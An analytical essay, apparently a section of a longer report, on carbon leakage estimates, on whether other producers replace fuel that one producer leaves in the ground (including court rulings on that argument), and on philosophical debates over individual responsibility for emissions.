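Carbon prices have been low for most of their history, which makes their effects hard to measure. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021), an IMF working paper, uses energy prices instead. Energy prices vary much more between industries and countries, largely because of taxes, and firms should respond to expensive energy much as they would to a carbon price. The data cover 38 countries and 21 sectors from 2005 to 2015.

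They found that when energy became 10% more expensive in an industry, its emissions fell by about 5%. The carbon embodied in exports, meaning the emissions from producing them, fell by about 3%. The carbon embodied in imports hardly changed. The leakage rate then depends on how much a country trades compared with how much it emits:

$$L = \frac{0.32 \times \text{carbon in exports} + 0.016 \times \text{carbon in imports}}{0.52 \times \text{domestic emissions}}$$

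For the United States, a 10% rise in energy prices would cut domestic emissions by about 145 million tonnes, reduce the carbon in exports by about 8 million tonnes, and add less than 2 million tonnes to the carbon in imports. The formula assumes that foreigners consume as much carbon as before, so emissions abroad must rise by the sum of the two trade changes, about 10 million tonnes. That is 7% of the domestic cut, which is the leakage rate. For Luxembourg, whose imports contain more carbon than the country emits, the rate is 44%.

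The average leakage rate across countries is 25%, but this gives Luxembourg the same weight as China, whose rate is 14%. Weighted by emissions, the average is about 15%. The unweighted average also falls to 15% when Misch and Wingender allow EU countries to respond to energy prices differently from other countries. Leakage is also lower when countries act together. The rate is 22% for Germany alone and 35% for Belgium alone, but 15% for a bloc of 14 EU countries and Britain.

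Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) estimated a higher leakage rate, roughly 40%, for the Kyoto Protocol. They combined the increase in carbon imports by countries that had accepted Kyoto targets with an earlier estimate of how far those countries had cut their emissions. Misch and Wingender report that this result remains controversial. A Kyoto target applied to a whole country, so researchers can't compare affected industries with unaffected ones in the same country. Anything else that changed the country's trade in those years, such as the boom in Chinese exports, can therefore look like leakage. Critics also find it unclear how the treaty would have caused leakage, since it bound governments and did not itself put a price on emissions.

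Böning, Di Nino and Folger (2023) reach a more alarming conclusion about the EU's trading system in a European Central Bank working paper, *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU, a lesson learned*. They compared regulated industries in the EU with the same industries elsewhere and with unregulated ones, from 2000 to 2016. After the system began in 2005, emissions from the regulated European industries fell by about 6 percentage points relative to the same industries abroad. Outside the EU, emissions from those industries rose by about 5% relative to other sectors. They treat this divergence as evidence of leakage. In their summary they write that the rise abroad "more than offset" the European cuts, but later in the paper they say it only partly undid what the system achieved.

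It is hard to tell how much of the rise the European system caused. Suppose that these industries emitted 100 units in the EU and 1,000 elsewhere, roughly in line with the EU's share of world emissions. A 6% cut in the EU would be 6 units, and a 5% rise elsewhere would be 50. If the cut had caused the whole rise, the leakage rate would be over 800%, far higher than in any of the models. Most of the rise must therefore have had other causes, such as growing demand for steel and power in developing countries. The rise is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows emissions to follow different trends in different places, though it is still significant when Böning and colleagues analyse growth rates instead. Some leakage may well have occurred, but we can't determine how much from the paper.

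Two other economists at the European Central Bank, Schroeder and Stracca, studied carbon taxes in *Carbon leakage and international cooperation*. They distinguish a country's territorial emissions, which occur inside its borders, from its consumption emissions, which come from supplying what its people buy, anywhere in the world. If a tax reduces territorial emissions and leaves consumption emissions unchanged, the country may be importing what it used to make. They found roughly this pattern. Territorial emissions fell significantly from about three years after a tax began, while consumption emissions fell by less, and that fall was not statistically significant.

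That result is compatible with complete leakage, but also with much less, because emissions may have fallen without the study detecting it. Schroeder and Stracca also say that they did not directly measure emissions in other countries. Their comparison between countries is more informative. Consumption emissions fell significantly after a carbon tax in countries that trade less than the median, but not in countries that trade more.

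Leakage can be high for a small open economy inside a larger climate policy. In *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020), Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart use a model to estimate that about 70% of the emissions cut from a Danish economy-wide carbon tax would leak, which they attribute to EU climate policies. Denmark shares an emissions cap with its neighbours, so part of the leakage is the waterbed effect and has little to do with the usual worry about factories moving to countries without a carbon price.

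### Have researchers missed most of the leakage?

A sceptic can accept all the low estimates and still doubt that leakage is low, because much of the ex-post evidence comes from the EU's system, which for years gave heavy industry little reason to leave. According to Bruegel's *Europe's emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy, of industrial competitiveness* (2026), free permits have covered more than 90% of the EU's industrial emissions. Until 2012, carbon-intensive industries received more permits than they needed. Bruegel cites an estimate that 15 sectors made €26–46 billion in windfall profits between 2008 and 2019. Most of the trade studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed cover the period of generous free permits. Teusch and colleagues, whose data extend well beyond Europe, also suggest free permits as one reason they found only moderate leakage. The average carbon price across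 their plants was still only about $11 a tonne at the end of 2021.

A low carbon price doesn't necessarily produce a low leakage rate, however, because the rate is a ratio. If a low price cuts emissions by 5 tonnes and one of them leaks, and a price twice as high cuts emissions by 10 tonnes and two of them leak, the rate is 20% both times. A low price does make leakage harder to detect among all the other things that affect trade. The rate would rise with the price if firms put up with small costs but moved once the costs passed some threshold. This is plausible, since moving a steelworks is expensive, and Misch and Wingender warn that large price increases may trigger different responses from small ones. But Chinese firms moved investment when the price was $5 a tonne, so a high price wasn't what made them move it.

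Free permits are a better explanation because they can change the leakage rate. Suppose a steelmaker receives free permits only as long as it keeps producing. It can still make money by using a cleaner furnace and selling the permits it no longer needs, but it gains much less by closing the plant. Emissions then fall mainly because production gets cleaner, and cleaner production leaves no lost output for foreign mills to replace. A low leakage rate under these rules doesn't show that the rate would stay low if steelmakers had to pay for every permit.

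Free permits also seem to have weakened the cuts. Bruegel reports that industrial emissions in the EU fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, while emissions in the energy sector, where firms had to buy most of their permits, fell by nearly 30%. Much of the European cut therefore came from power stations, which have few competitors outside the EU. This helps explain how the system could reduce emissions with little visible effect on trade. It also means that the industries most likely to leak have had the mildest test, so I think the sceptic is largely right on this point.

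The sceptic also objects to the method of ex-post studies, which usually compare firms or countries that face a carbon price with others that don't. If the policy makes oil cheaper everywhere, both groups pay the lower price, and the comparison can't detect the effect. Caron (2022), as summarised by Chen and colleagues, argues that such studies can't estimate leakage across the whole economy. The omission could be important. Böning and colleagues mention a European Commission estimate that leakage from the EU is around 8%, most of it because people elsewhere burn more fossil fuel when Europeans burn less, and a study of steel imports would miss nearly all of that leakage.

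But comparisons of this kind also miss some reductions in emissions abroad. If a foreign firm copies a cleaner furnace developed because of a European carbon price, its emissions fall too, and the difference between the two groups gets smaller. Chen and colleagues found no ex-post evidence on this channel in the studies they reviewed. Misch and Wingender say that their estimate could be too low because it leaves out fuel prices, and too high because it leaves out technology that develops over a longer period. Nobody has measured both effects well enough to say which is larger.

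We also can't assume that the models give the true rate of leakage and the measurements understate it. Modellers take many of their assumptions about trade from past data, so if carbon costs had little effect on trade in the past, the models will tend to predict little effect in future. Many models also assume that capital can't move between countries, so they leave out the shift in investment, which is the clearest effect in the ex-post studies.

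I think leakage is usually partial. The averages from trade data are between about 13% and 25%, the mean of the models is 27%, and adding the fuel channel to the trade estimates would probably raise them somewhat. An average between a tenth and a third would fit most of this evidence, but I can't justify a confident estimate of any single number. The rate can be much higher for basic metals, for electricity that crosses a state border, and for countries as small and open as Luxembourg or Denmark, so governments in these positions can't rely on the average. Osborne's remark about exported jobs would require close to complete leakage for a large economy, and none of the measurements establishes that.

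Better evidence on heavy industry may come soon. By 2021 an EU permit cost about $80, twelve times its 2016 price, and from 2026 the EU is gradually replacing free permits with a charge on imports. If free permits have been holding leakage down, phasing them out should make it appear in the trade figures for steel and cement, unless the import charge prevents it as intended. If leakage stays low, economists will have to work out whether the charge worked or the risk was always small.

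## If one producer stops extracting fuel, do others replace it?

A frontier developer that holds back is limiting its own supply of a product that rivals would readily sell to its customers. In climate policy, this is closer to a country or company leaving its oil, gas or coal in the ground than to a carbon tax, which restrains the people who burn fuel. The usual objection to leaving fuel in the ground is that it achieves nothing, because the world will buy the same fuel from someone else. *Market substitution* occurs when other producers supply what a restrained producer no longer does.

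When one producer stops extracting fuel, fuel becomes scarcer and its price rises. Rivals then drill wells that would have been unprofitable at the old price. But buyers also face the higher price, and some of them drive less or buy an electric car. How much of the lost fuel rivals replace depends on how strongly they react to the price compared with buyers.

### The replacement rate

The calculation resembles the one for a country that burns less fuel, except that the price rises instead of falling. Suppose the world produces and burns fuel containing E tonnes of carbon, and the restrained producer's rivals supply a share r of it. When the price rises by 1%, the rivals produce e% more and buyers everywhere use d% less.

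Now the producer cuts its output by a small amount, C tonnes, and the price rises by a fraction p. Rivals produce more:

$$\text{rise in rivals' output} = e \cdot p \cdot rE$$

Buyers use less:

$$\text{fall in world consumption} = d \cdot p \cdot E$$

Consumption has to fall by the original cut minus whatever the rivals add:

$$d \cdot p \cdot E = C - e \cdot p \cdot rE$$

Solving for p gives p = C / [E(d + r·e)]. Putting that into the rise in rivals' output and dividing by C gives the leakage rate:

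$$L = \frac{r \cdot e}{r \cdot e + d}$$

With r = 0.9, e = 1 and d = 0.5, the formula gives 0.9/1.4, or about 64%. Suppose the world burns 1,000 tonnes, and the producer supplies 100 of them, then cuts its output by 10. The price rises by about 0.7%, rivals produce 6.4 tonnes more, and buyers use 3.6 tonnes less.

In the earlier example of a country that burned less fuel, the same elasticities gave leakage of only 29%. The two leakage rates add up to about 100%, and Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*. If a country extracts one tonne less and also burns one tonne less, the world price doesn't change, so other countries have no reason to extract or burn a different amount, and world emissions fall by exactly one tonne. The savings from the two cuts must therefore add up to one tonne. If cutting consumption alone would save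 0.7 tonnes, cutting extraction alone would save 0.3.

So low leakage from carbon taxes doesn't mean that leakage will be low when a producer cuts extraction. If suppliers respond strongly to the price, most of the coal that a country stops burning stays in the ground, but when a country mines less, other mines open. Suppliers of coal for power stations may well respond this strongly.

Small producers face somewhat more leakage than large ones, for the same reason that small countries do when they burn less fuel. With the same elasticities, leakage is 50% for a producer with half the market and 67% for one with a negligible share.

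The formula applies only to fuel that the producer would otherwise have extracted at a profit. Closing a well that was about to shut anyway removes nothing from the market. This is the same "caused by the cut" condition as before, and it matters because some companies now propose to buy oil wells, retire them and sell carbon credits for the emissions avoided.

### When replacement is complete

L reaches 100% only if d is zero or e is infinite. If d is zero, buyers use the same amount of fuel whatever it costs, so the price rises until rivals have replaced all the missing fuel. If e is infinite, rivals can expand without their costs rising, so they replace all of it at the original price. *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) treats both conditions as implausible for oil. People can drive less or change cars, and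 the oil price would be unlikely to fluctuate as it does if producers could always add another barrel at the same cost.

Leakage can still come close to 100%. In the example above, it is 90% if d is 0.1 instead of 0.5, or if d stays at 0.5 and e rises to 5.

A cartel can choose to replace all the production that another producer cuts. If OPEC, the group of large oil exporters, decided to hold the oil price fixed, it would pump an extra barrel for every barrel that somebody else withdrew from the market. It could do this even if its members' costs rose with output, as long as they had spare oil and a reason to defend the price.

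At the other extreme, a theory of exhaustible resources that goes back to Harold Hotelling in 1931 implies no leakage in the long run. In this theory, owners eventually extract all their fuel and choose only when to do it, so a higher price makes rivals extract sooner but not more in total. Prest and colleagues reject this because the theory has weak empirical support and assumes that no fuel stays in the ground for good, even if cheap alternatives make it worthless.

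### Estimates for oil and gas

Replacement can't be observed directly. If a well in New Mexico closes and a producer on another continent pumps more oil in response, no record links the two. The published figures therefore come from models of the oil market, not from measurements like those economists have made of carbon taxes.

Prest and colleagues collected 21 published estimates of how strongly demand for crude oil responds to price over the long run, and nine of how strongly supply does. The averages are 0.33 for demand and 0.42 for supply. For a small producer, these give a leakage rate of 0.42/(0.33 + 0.42), or 56%. To allow for the spread in the estimates, the researchers also drew one estimate at random from each list 10,000 times, and the mean leakage rate was 57%.

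They then allowed for some oil being dirtier than other oil. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of emissions from extraction to the exhaust pipe, and an average barrel causes about 520. If average oil replaces 57% of an oil-sands barrel, the replacement emits about 300 kilograms, so world emissions fall by 350 kilograms. If other oil-sands producers supply the replacement, emissions fall by 280 kilograms.

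Across 1.53 million such simulations, cutting oil production lowered world emissions in nearly 99% of cases. This result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the highest leakage rate the collected elasticities allow is 82%, so no simulation could have produced full replacement. The few failures must come from dirtier oil replacing cleaner oil. The 99% therefore measures how likely the replacement oil is to be clean enough for emissions to fall, assuming the oil market works roughly as past studies suggest. The simulations don't cover a cartel that defends a price.

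Fæhn and colleagues examined what OPEC might do if Norway extracted less oil. Norway pumps around 2% of the world's oil and burns less than 0.3%, so it can cut far more production than consumption. In their main case, OPEC adjusts its output to earn as much as possible, while other producers take the price as given. For every tonne of carbon dioxide in the oil that Norway leaves in the ground, rivals supply oil containing 0.55 tonnes. Some buyers switch from oil to coal and gas, which adds another 0.09 tonnes. Differences in extraction emissions between Norwegian and foreign oilfields add about 0.01. World emissions fall by the remaining 0.35 tonnes.

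They repeated the calculation with other assumptions:

| Assumption about the oil market | Net fall in world emissions per tonne Norway leaves in the ground |
|---|---|
| OPEC maximises its income (main case) | 0.35 |
| OPEC competes like other producers | 0.38 |
| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 0.49 |
| OPEC keeps the oil price fixed | 0.005 |
| Supply is twice as responsive as demand | 0.20 |
| Demand is twice as responsive as supply | 0.53 |

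Norway's cut has almost no effect if OPEC fixes the price and removes about half a tonne if OPEC fixes its output. The geology and the customers are the same in both cases, and only the policy of one dominant rival differs. An outside observer can't infer that policy from the market's past behaviour with much confidence.

Even though other producers would replace most of the oil, Fæhn and colleagues recommend that Norway make about two thirds of its contribution to lower world emissions by extracting less. Norway's least profitable oil costs little to give up, while further cuts in what Norwegians burn, mostly in transport, are expensive. Relying on lower consumption alone would more than double the cost of reaching the same target. The recommended share depends on the oil market, and falls to a quarter if supply is twice as responsive to price as demand.

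The same reasoning applies to a producer that expands. In 2014 Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus studied Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline that would have carried oil from the Canadian oil sands to the United States. They estimated that each extra barrel of production would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels (reported in Davis 2014, *Keystone XL, global oil supplies, and climate implications of fossil fuel infrastructure*). The other 0.4 would displace oil from elsewhere, so leakage is 40%, somewhat lower than in the two studies above.

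Lazarus and Erickson estimated that the Keystone pipeline's total effect on emissions would be between zero and 110 million tonnes a year. The US State Department had estimated 1 to 27 million, without allowing for any effect on the world oil price. Most of the width of the new range comes from uncertainty about whether the oil-sands companies would have produced the same oil anyway and sent it by rail, which is a separate issue from leakage. In a reply to critics, *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either*, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) acknowledged "deep uncertainties" in their own analysis too.

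Prest (2022) modelled a ban on leasing US government land for oil and gas in *Supply-Side Reforms to Oil and Gas Production on Federal Lands*. After accounting for leakage, the ban would cut emissions by about a quarter of what the government had originally expected from the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's programme for power stations, and would cost $5 billion a year in royalties. A later analysis by Prest, Resources for the Future's *How Would More Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Emissions?*, gives a central estimate of 1.2 billion tonnes of extra emissions from a leasing boom, with a likely range of 0.6 to 2.1 billion.

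This may not hold for cuts to gas extraction alone. Gas competes with coal in power stations, so a gas shortage can raise emissions by making utilities burn more coal. Fæhn and colleagues left Norwegian gas out of their analysis because they could not tell whether cutting it would raise or lower world emissions.

Industry studies sometimes assume the replacement rate instead of estimating it. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, examined a scenario in which Norway develops no new fields and other countries' exports replace all the lost oil and gas. It compared the emissions from producing, transporting and refining the two supplies. Hydrocarbon Engineering's news item *Wood Mackenzie* reports that the study, which the Norwegian oil company Aker BP commissioned, found that emissions would rise.

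That may be true of the scenario, since Norwegian extraction is comparatively clean, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that other producers replace all the oil. Most of the emissions from oil come from burning it. In the figures Fæhn and colleagues use, burning 1,000 tonnes of oil releases about 3,070 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while extracting it adds about 90 tonnes in Norway and 300 in other countries outside OPEC. Ignoring any switch to coal and gas, rivals would therefore have to replace about 94% of the oil before Norway's restraint raised world emissions.

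### Market substitution in court

Courts have had to decide whether a government or company may assume that others will replace the fuel. The case with the most detailed discussion of the economics concerns coal in Wyoming. The Bureau of Land Management, which oversees mining on much of the US government's land, approved four leases that would extend the lives of two mines, which together produced about a fifth of American coal. Burning the coal from the leases would release some 382 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 6% of the country's emissions in 2008.

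American law required the Bureau of Land Management to compare the effects of granting the coal leases with those of refusing them. The agency concluded that emissions would not really differ, because other mines would supply the coal. Two environmental groups sued. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit ruled for them and ordered the agency to redo its analysis.

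The agency had relied on forecasts that demand for coal would grow. The judges objected that growing demand doesn't show what happens when supply shrinks. The agency could be right only if losing two mines that produced half of the region's coal left the price unchanged, or if no utility used less coal when the price rose. The agency also undermined its own case by praising Wyoming coal as cheap and writing that any replacement would be "more costly", since a higher price is a reason to expect buyers to use less.

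According to E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*, the court held that the agency lacked the data for its conclusion. It added that assuming perfect substitution would have been unlawful even with more data, because the assumption was "irrational" and contrary to basic principles of supply and demand. That slightly overstates the economics, since full replacement is a limiting case of supply and demand, and coal may come closer to it than oil does. But the agency had assumed that other mines would replace all of the coal. If they had replaced 90% of it, refusing the leases would still have cut emissions by about 38 million tonnes a year, before counting emissions from whatever the utilities burned instead.

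The environmental groups won even though their comments to the agency had offered no factual support for their objection to the replacement theory and had not suggested an economic model. The burden was on the agency because it relied on the theory. The victory was limited, however, because the court left the leases in force, and mining had already begun under three of the four.

A court in Australia went further and turned down a mine at Rocky Hill in New South Wales, where Gloucester Resources wanted to dig 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years. In most climate cases, courts decide only whether an official followed the law, but as Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7*, points out, in this one the judge had to decide on the merits whether the mine should go ahead. One argument for the mine was that if the court refused it, a new mine in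 another country would supply the same coking coal, the kind used to make steel.

In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), Chief Judge Brian Preston of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales rejected the argument that a foreign mine would fill the gap if the proposed mine were refused. He said this would depend on demand, other sources of supply and any difference in price, and that without evidence about these, "no assumption can be made" that it would happen. Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case* reproduces the passage. Preston also thought that developing countries might restrict their own mines, perhaps encouraged by the example of richer countries. The mine had other problems, including its effect on the landscape and neighbouring land, so the ruling doesn't show that a weak substitution argument is enough reason to refuse a project.

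The two courts agree on the burden of proof but differ slightly on what a better-prepared applicant could prove. Under the Australian reasoning, a company with good market evidence might still show that substitution would occur. In the American court's view, the kind of evidence the agency used could not support a claim of perfect substitution.

In the 2024 *Finch* case, Britain's Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that the environmental assessment for oil wells at Horse Hill should have counted emissions from burning the oil as well as from the site. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, had challenged Surrey County Council's approval of the wells. The court reasoned that anyone who extracts oil can be sure somebody will burn it, which it could establish without a market model. Enerdata's *The UK sets tougher guidance for North Sea extraction projects* reports that the government has since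 required North Sea operators to include these emissions in their assessments.

The question in *Finch* was which emissions count as effects of a project, not how much fuel others would have supplied instead. The Wyoming case concerned the difference in emissions between granting the leases and refusing them, which depends on the replacement rate, but the emissions from Horse Hill's oil are the same whatever rivals do. A council can know that total without knowing how far refusal would reduce world emissions, and the ruling still allows it to approve the wells once it knows the total.

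Two Dutch courts treated this question differently in the same case. Milieudefensie, an environmental group, asked for an order making Shell reduce its emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burn. Shell replied that competitors would take its place. In 2021 the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, though it only had to make a serious effort to meet that target for its customers' emissions. The court held that Shell was responsible for its own part even if competitors would replace it. On that view, Milieudefensie did not have to prove how much of Shell's fuel competitors would replace.

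The Court of Appeal of The Hague overturned the order in 2024. It accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but it found no agreed standard for setting a specific percentage for one company. Another reason was its doubt that an order covering customers' emissions would reduce emissions. Shell sells a lot of fuel that other companies produce, and it could comply by giving up that trade, which others would then take over.

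This looks like the argument that the American court called irrational, but the facts are different. When a mine closes, somebody has to dig up other coal to replace its output, usually at a higher cost, whereas petrol that one trader stops reselling still exists, and another trader can sell it for about the same price. In the formula, e is very large for resale, so it is reasonable to expect nearly full replacement. The appeal court's doubt about Shell's trading business therefore gives little support to an oil company that argues other producers would replace the output of its wells. It is still disputed whether the replacement rate matters at all to a company's legal duty, and Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

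## Is one emitter at fault if climate change would happen anyway?

Shell's defence, that competitors would take its place, raises the older philosophical question of whether anyone can be at fault for a harm that would happen without them. Climate ethicists usually discuss this question using a much smaller emitter, one person out for a drive. The driver can use both of the excuses that Glover distinguished, and people debating individual emissions often conflate them.

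### The Sunday drive

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, asks whether it is wrong to drive a fuel-inefficient SUV on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He chooses a wasteful trip so that nobody can defend it as a way of getting to work. He accepts that climate change is serious and that the drive seems wrong. But he thinks this feeling needs a moral principle to support it, and he concludes that none of the candidates he examines does.

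The most natural principle is that we shouldn't harm other people. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that an act normally causes a harm only if it is necessary or sufficient for that harm. The drive isn't necessary for climate change, which will happen even if the driver stays home. It isn't sufficient either, because one person's emissions would do no damage if nobody else emitted.

Sinnott-Armstrong allows an exception. Suppose it takes three people to push a car off a cliff with someone trapped inside, and five are already pushing. If a sixth person joins in, that person's push is neither necessary nor sufficient for the death, but it still helps to cause it. He says this is because the sixth person intends the death and because pushing people off cliffs is unusual. We often pick out a cause by its being unusual. A fire needs both oxygen and a struck match, and we blame the match because the oxygen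 is always there. The Sunday driver intends no harm and does something ordinary, so Sinnott-Armstrong compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already in flood.

Neither reason is secure. In *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, Vance (2025) changes the story so that everyone pushes the car only to get some light exercise, knowing that the person inside will die but not intending it. A jogger who joins them for the same reason still seems to act wrongly. As for unusual acts, a set of lecture notes on Sinnott-Armstrong's paper, also titled *It's Not My Fault*, points out that owning slaves was once common. Sinnott-Armstrong can answer that owning a slave is enough by itself to harm someone, so the test doesn't apply. But if people in some town pushed cars off the cliff every Sunday for exercise, the custom wouldn't excuse a sixth pusher.

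### The other principles

Sinnott-Armstrong rejects the argument that the drive is wrong because it would be terrible if everyone did the same. He replies that it would also be terrible if nobody had children, yet a person who decides not to have any does nothing wrong. He is also not persuaded that we must already obey the laws a good government would pass. If the government ought to raise the tax on petrol, it doesn't follow that drivers should work out what they would owe and send a cheque to the treasury.

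Under another principle, an act is wrong if it makes someone a member of a group whose actions together cause harm. He objects with the example of an airport where everyone is talking so loudly that some passengers miss their flights. One traveller says, loudly enough for a friend to hear, "I wish everyone would be quiet." She has joined the group that causes the harm, but he doesn't think she has done anything immoral, since the others will talk anyway. In his second example, the government sends everybody a cheque for $600 and will have to cut programmes for the poor if they all cash them. He thinks no one person has a duty to refuse the money when everyone else will take it.

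The drive could be wrong for setting a bad example only if the driver were very popular and had many imitators, and even then their combined effect would probably be small. *Against Individual Responsibility (Sinnott-Armstrong)*, another set of teaching notes, says that burning a gallon of fuel adds carbon dioxide to the air in about the same proportion as a drop of water adds to a flood one metre deep and five times the size of Central Park. Fifty years of weekly drives would add a little over half a cup to that flood.

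That leaves the idea that the drive is wrong because it raises the risk of harm. Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that it does, but his main reply is that nearly everything we do adds a little risk to somebody, so a ban on adding risk would forbid almost everything. The same teaching notes take this to extremes and point out that a person who goes for a run breathes out more carbon dioxide. (That is a poor example, since the carbon in our breath comes from food, and the plants took it out of the air not long before.)

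### A duty to press governments

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks governments are at fault, and that some countries emit enough to cause climate change by themselves. If a bridge is unsafe, the government should repair it. If it doesn't, a citizen has no duty to fill in one of the cracks, but does have a duty to press the government to act. On climate change, this means voting for candidates who will change the law, supporting organisations that work on the problem, and protesting. He would rather someone enjoyed the Sunday drive while campaigning to make such drives illegal than only gave up driving. He grants that staying at home may be morally better than going, but denies that it is a duty.

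The lecture notes on Sinnott-Armstrong's paper question this, because one voter or one letter hardly ever changes a government's policy. If the driver is excused because staying at home on Sunday would make no difference, it is hard to see why someone who doesn't vote isn't excused for the same reason. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that a vote has a small chance of deciding something very important, but he would then need to explain why small chances matter for voting and not for driving.

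### A small chance of a large harm

Several philosophers, including Avram Hiller, Shelly Kagan, John Nolt and John Broome, think that small chances count in both places. In Kagan's best-known example, a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the order, but one in every 25 triggers it, and the farm then kills 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected harm is one dead chicken, the same as if the butcher killed each bird to order.

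The general case works the same way. If every N-th unit of emissions triggers a harm H, and the emitter has no idea how close the next trigger is, then

$$\text{expected harm of one unit} = \frac{1}{N} \times H = \frac{H}{N}$$

If every 500,000th drive leads to a death, for example, one drive has a 1 in 500,000 chance of causing a death. Anyone judging how serious a drive is can therefore count it as causing 1/500,000 of a death.

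The result doesn't depend on the harm arriving in a single jump. Let D(n) be the total harm when the world has emitted n units, so that one more unit adds D(n + 1) − D(n). If the emitter thinks the present total is equally likely to be any of N successive numbers, starting with m, the expected harm is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=m}^{m+N-1}\big[D(n+1)-D(n)\big] = \frac{D(m+N)-D(m)}{N}$$

because everything between the first and last terms cancels out. Ten small jumps, one large one and a smooth slope all give the same answer, provided that N units do the same harm in total. So the emitter doesn't have to know where the thresholds are, or even whether there are any.

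Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, concludes that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. He thinks we should judge an act by its expected results when we can't know its actual ones, as we do with drunk driving. This also answers the worry that a principle about risk would forbid everything, because expected harm is weighed against an act's benefits, and most everyday risks bring worthwhile benefits.

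### How much harm does one person do?

In 2011, Nolt tried to estimate how much harm one person's emissions cause. Kawall (2011) describes the calculation in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*. Nolt estimated that an average American born in 1960 would be responsible for about one two-billionth of the greenhouse gases behind climate change by 2040. He then supposed that climate change would cause the suffering or death of two billion people over the next thousand years. One two-billionth of two billion is one, so the average American would be responsible for the suffering or death of one person.

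Other accounts of the paper put the figure at two people, and the Grantham Centre's *Calculating individual contributions to climate change* puts it at one or two. The figure depends on the total number of victims assumed, since the same share of four billion people would be two. Nolt's figure is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate, because nobody can say with confidence how many people will suffer from climate change over a thousand years, and "suffering or death" covers everything from a ruined harvest to a fatal heatwave.

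Later estimates are lower. A study reported in The Daily Star's *3 Americans create enough emissions to kill one* found one premature death from heat for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide added beyond the 2020 rate of emissions. Over their lifetimes, 3.5 Americans emit that much, so each is responsible for a little under a third of a death. Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, very tentatively estimates the harm at six or seven years of life in total if the world responds weakly to climate change, and about half a year if it responds moderately well.

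Burning a gallon of petrol produces about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so on the mortality study's figures, roughly 500,000 Sunday drives of one gallon each would cause one death. If an American's lifetime emissions are about 1,270 tonnes, as the study implies, then one of Broome's estimates implies that each drive takes about 24 minutes off somebody's life, and the other implies a little under two minutes. Taking 24 minutes off a stranger's life for an afternoon's fun would need some justification, though it would be far less serious than killing someone. At two minutes, the drive seems more like the many small risks that people impose on each other every day.

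How much justification it needs depends on whether one person's pleasure can make up for another person's loss. *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All-Things-Considered?*, an article about Broome's 2012 book *Climate Matters*, explains his view that emitting is normally unjust, because it harms people and harming someone is normally an injustice to them. On that view, the driver's enjoyment wouldn't be enough. But Broome also thinks that people can avoid this injustice by offsetting, which means paying to prevent or remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. The Sunday drive would then be permissible for anyone who buys a reliable offset.

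Kawall objects to Nolt's method by imagining an evil genius who makes you choose between giving one person a lethal dose of poison and dividing the same dose among two billion people, none of whom would notice it. Nolt's arithmetic makes the two equally bad, which is absurd. Harm isn't always proportional to the dose, so we can't always divide a total harm by the number of doses.

In the climate case, though, other people's emissions may make the driver's position worse. The two billion people in the story have no other poison in their blood, while the atmosphere already holds everyone else's emissions, as Kawall acknowledges in a note. Suppose damage rises with the square of emissions, so that 100 units do 10,000 points of damage, an average of 100 points each. Since 99 units would do 9,801 points, the last unit adds 199. If damage accelerates like this, dividing the total equally understates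 the damage from one more drive.

Kawall also argues that an American who tried to live with almost no emissions might lose her job and her healthcare, and so take on as much suffering as she prevented. That may be a good argument against demanding zero emissions, but it doesn't excuse the Sunday driver, who would lose only an afternoon's entertainment.

### Slack and delay

The formula H/N assumes that the emitter has no idea how close the next threshold is. Budolfson thinks that real systems often have slack, which makes the chance of a difference much smaller than 1/N. Suppose a supermarket orders chickens in crates of 100 and sells between 230 and 270 a week. It orders three crates every week and throws away what it doesn't sell. One customer could change the order only if sales came to almost exactly 200 or 300, and they never do, so the chance is close to zero rather than 1/100. Budolfson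 also argues, in an undated draft, that nobody has to make a sacrifice they know to be futile.

This is a good objection to the butcher example if shops work that way, but slack can't reduce the average effect of a purchase. If the supermarket orders another crate whenever sales pass a multiple of 100, one customer in every hundred still triggers an order, and a customer far from the boundary is less likely to trigger one only because a customer near it is more likely to. To use slack as an excuse, a person needs evidence that they are far from the boundary. A supermarket manager has that evidence, but nobody knows how far the climate is from its next harmful threshold.

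Budolfson also has an argument that applies directly to emissions, which Vance quotes. If your emissions pushed the climate past a catastrophic threshold this week, somebody else's would have done so almost immediately had you stayed at home. So you could only have delayed the catastrophe, not prevented it. The world emits about 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or more than 1,100 tonnes a second, so it emits as much as a gallon of fuel produces in about eight millionths of a second. The excuse for driving is now that someone else will emit anyway, rather than that the drive is too small to matter.

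The argument works for any threshold that the world is certain to pass. But people will eventually stop emitting carbon dioxide, and because the gas stays in the air for centuries, the final total will be about 8.9 kilograms higher than if the driver had stayed at home. If a threshold lies within those last kilograms, the world will pass it only because of the drive. The chance of this is tiny, but the harm could be enormous, and since nobody knows where the final total will fall, the expected harm is again H/N.

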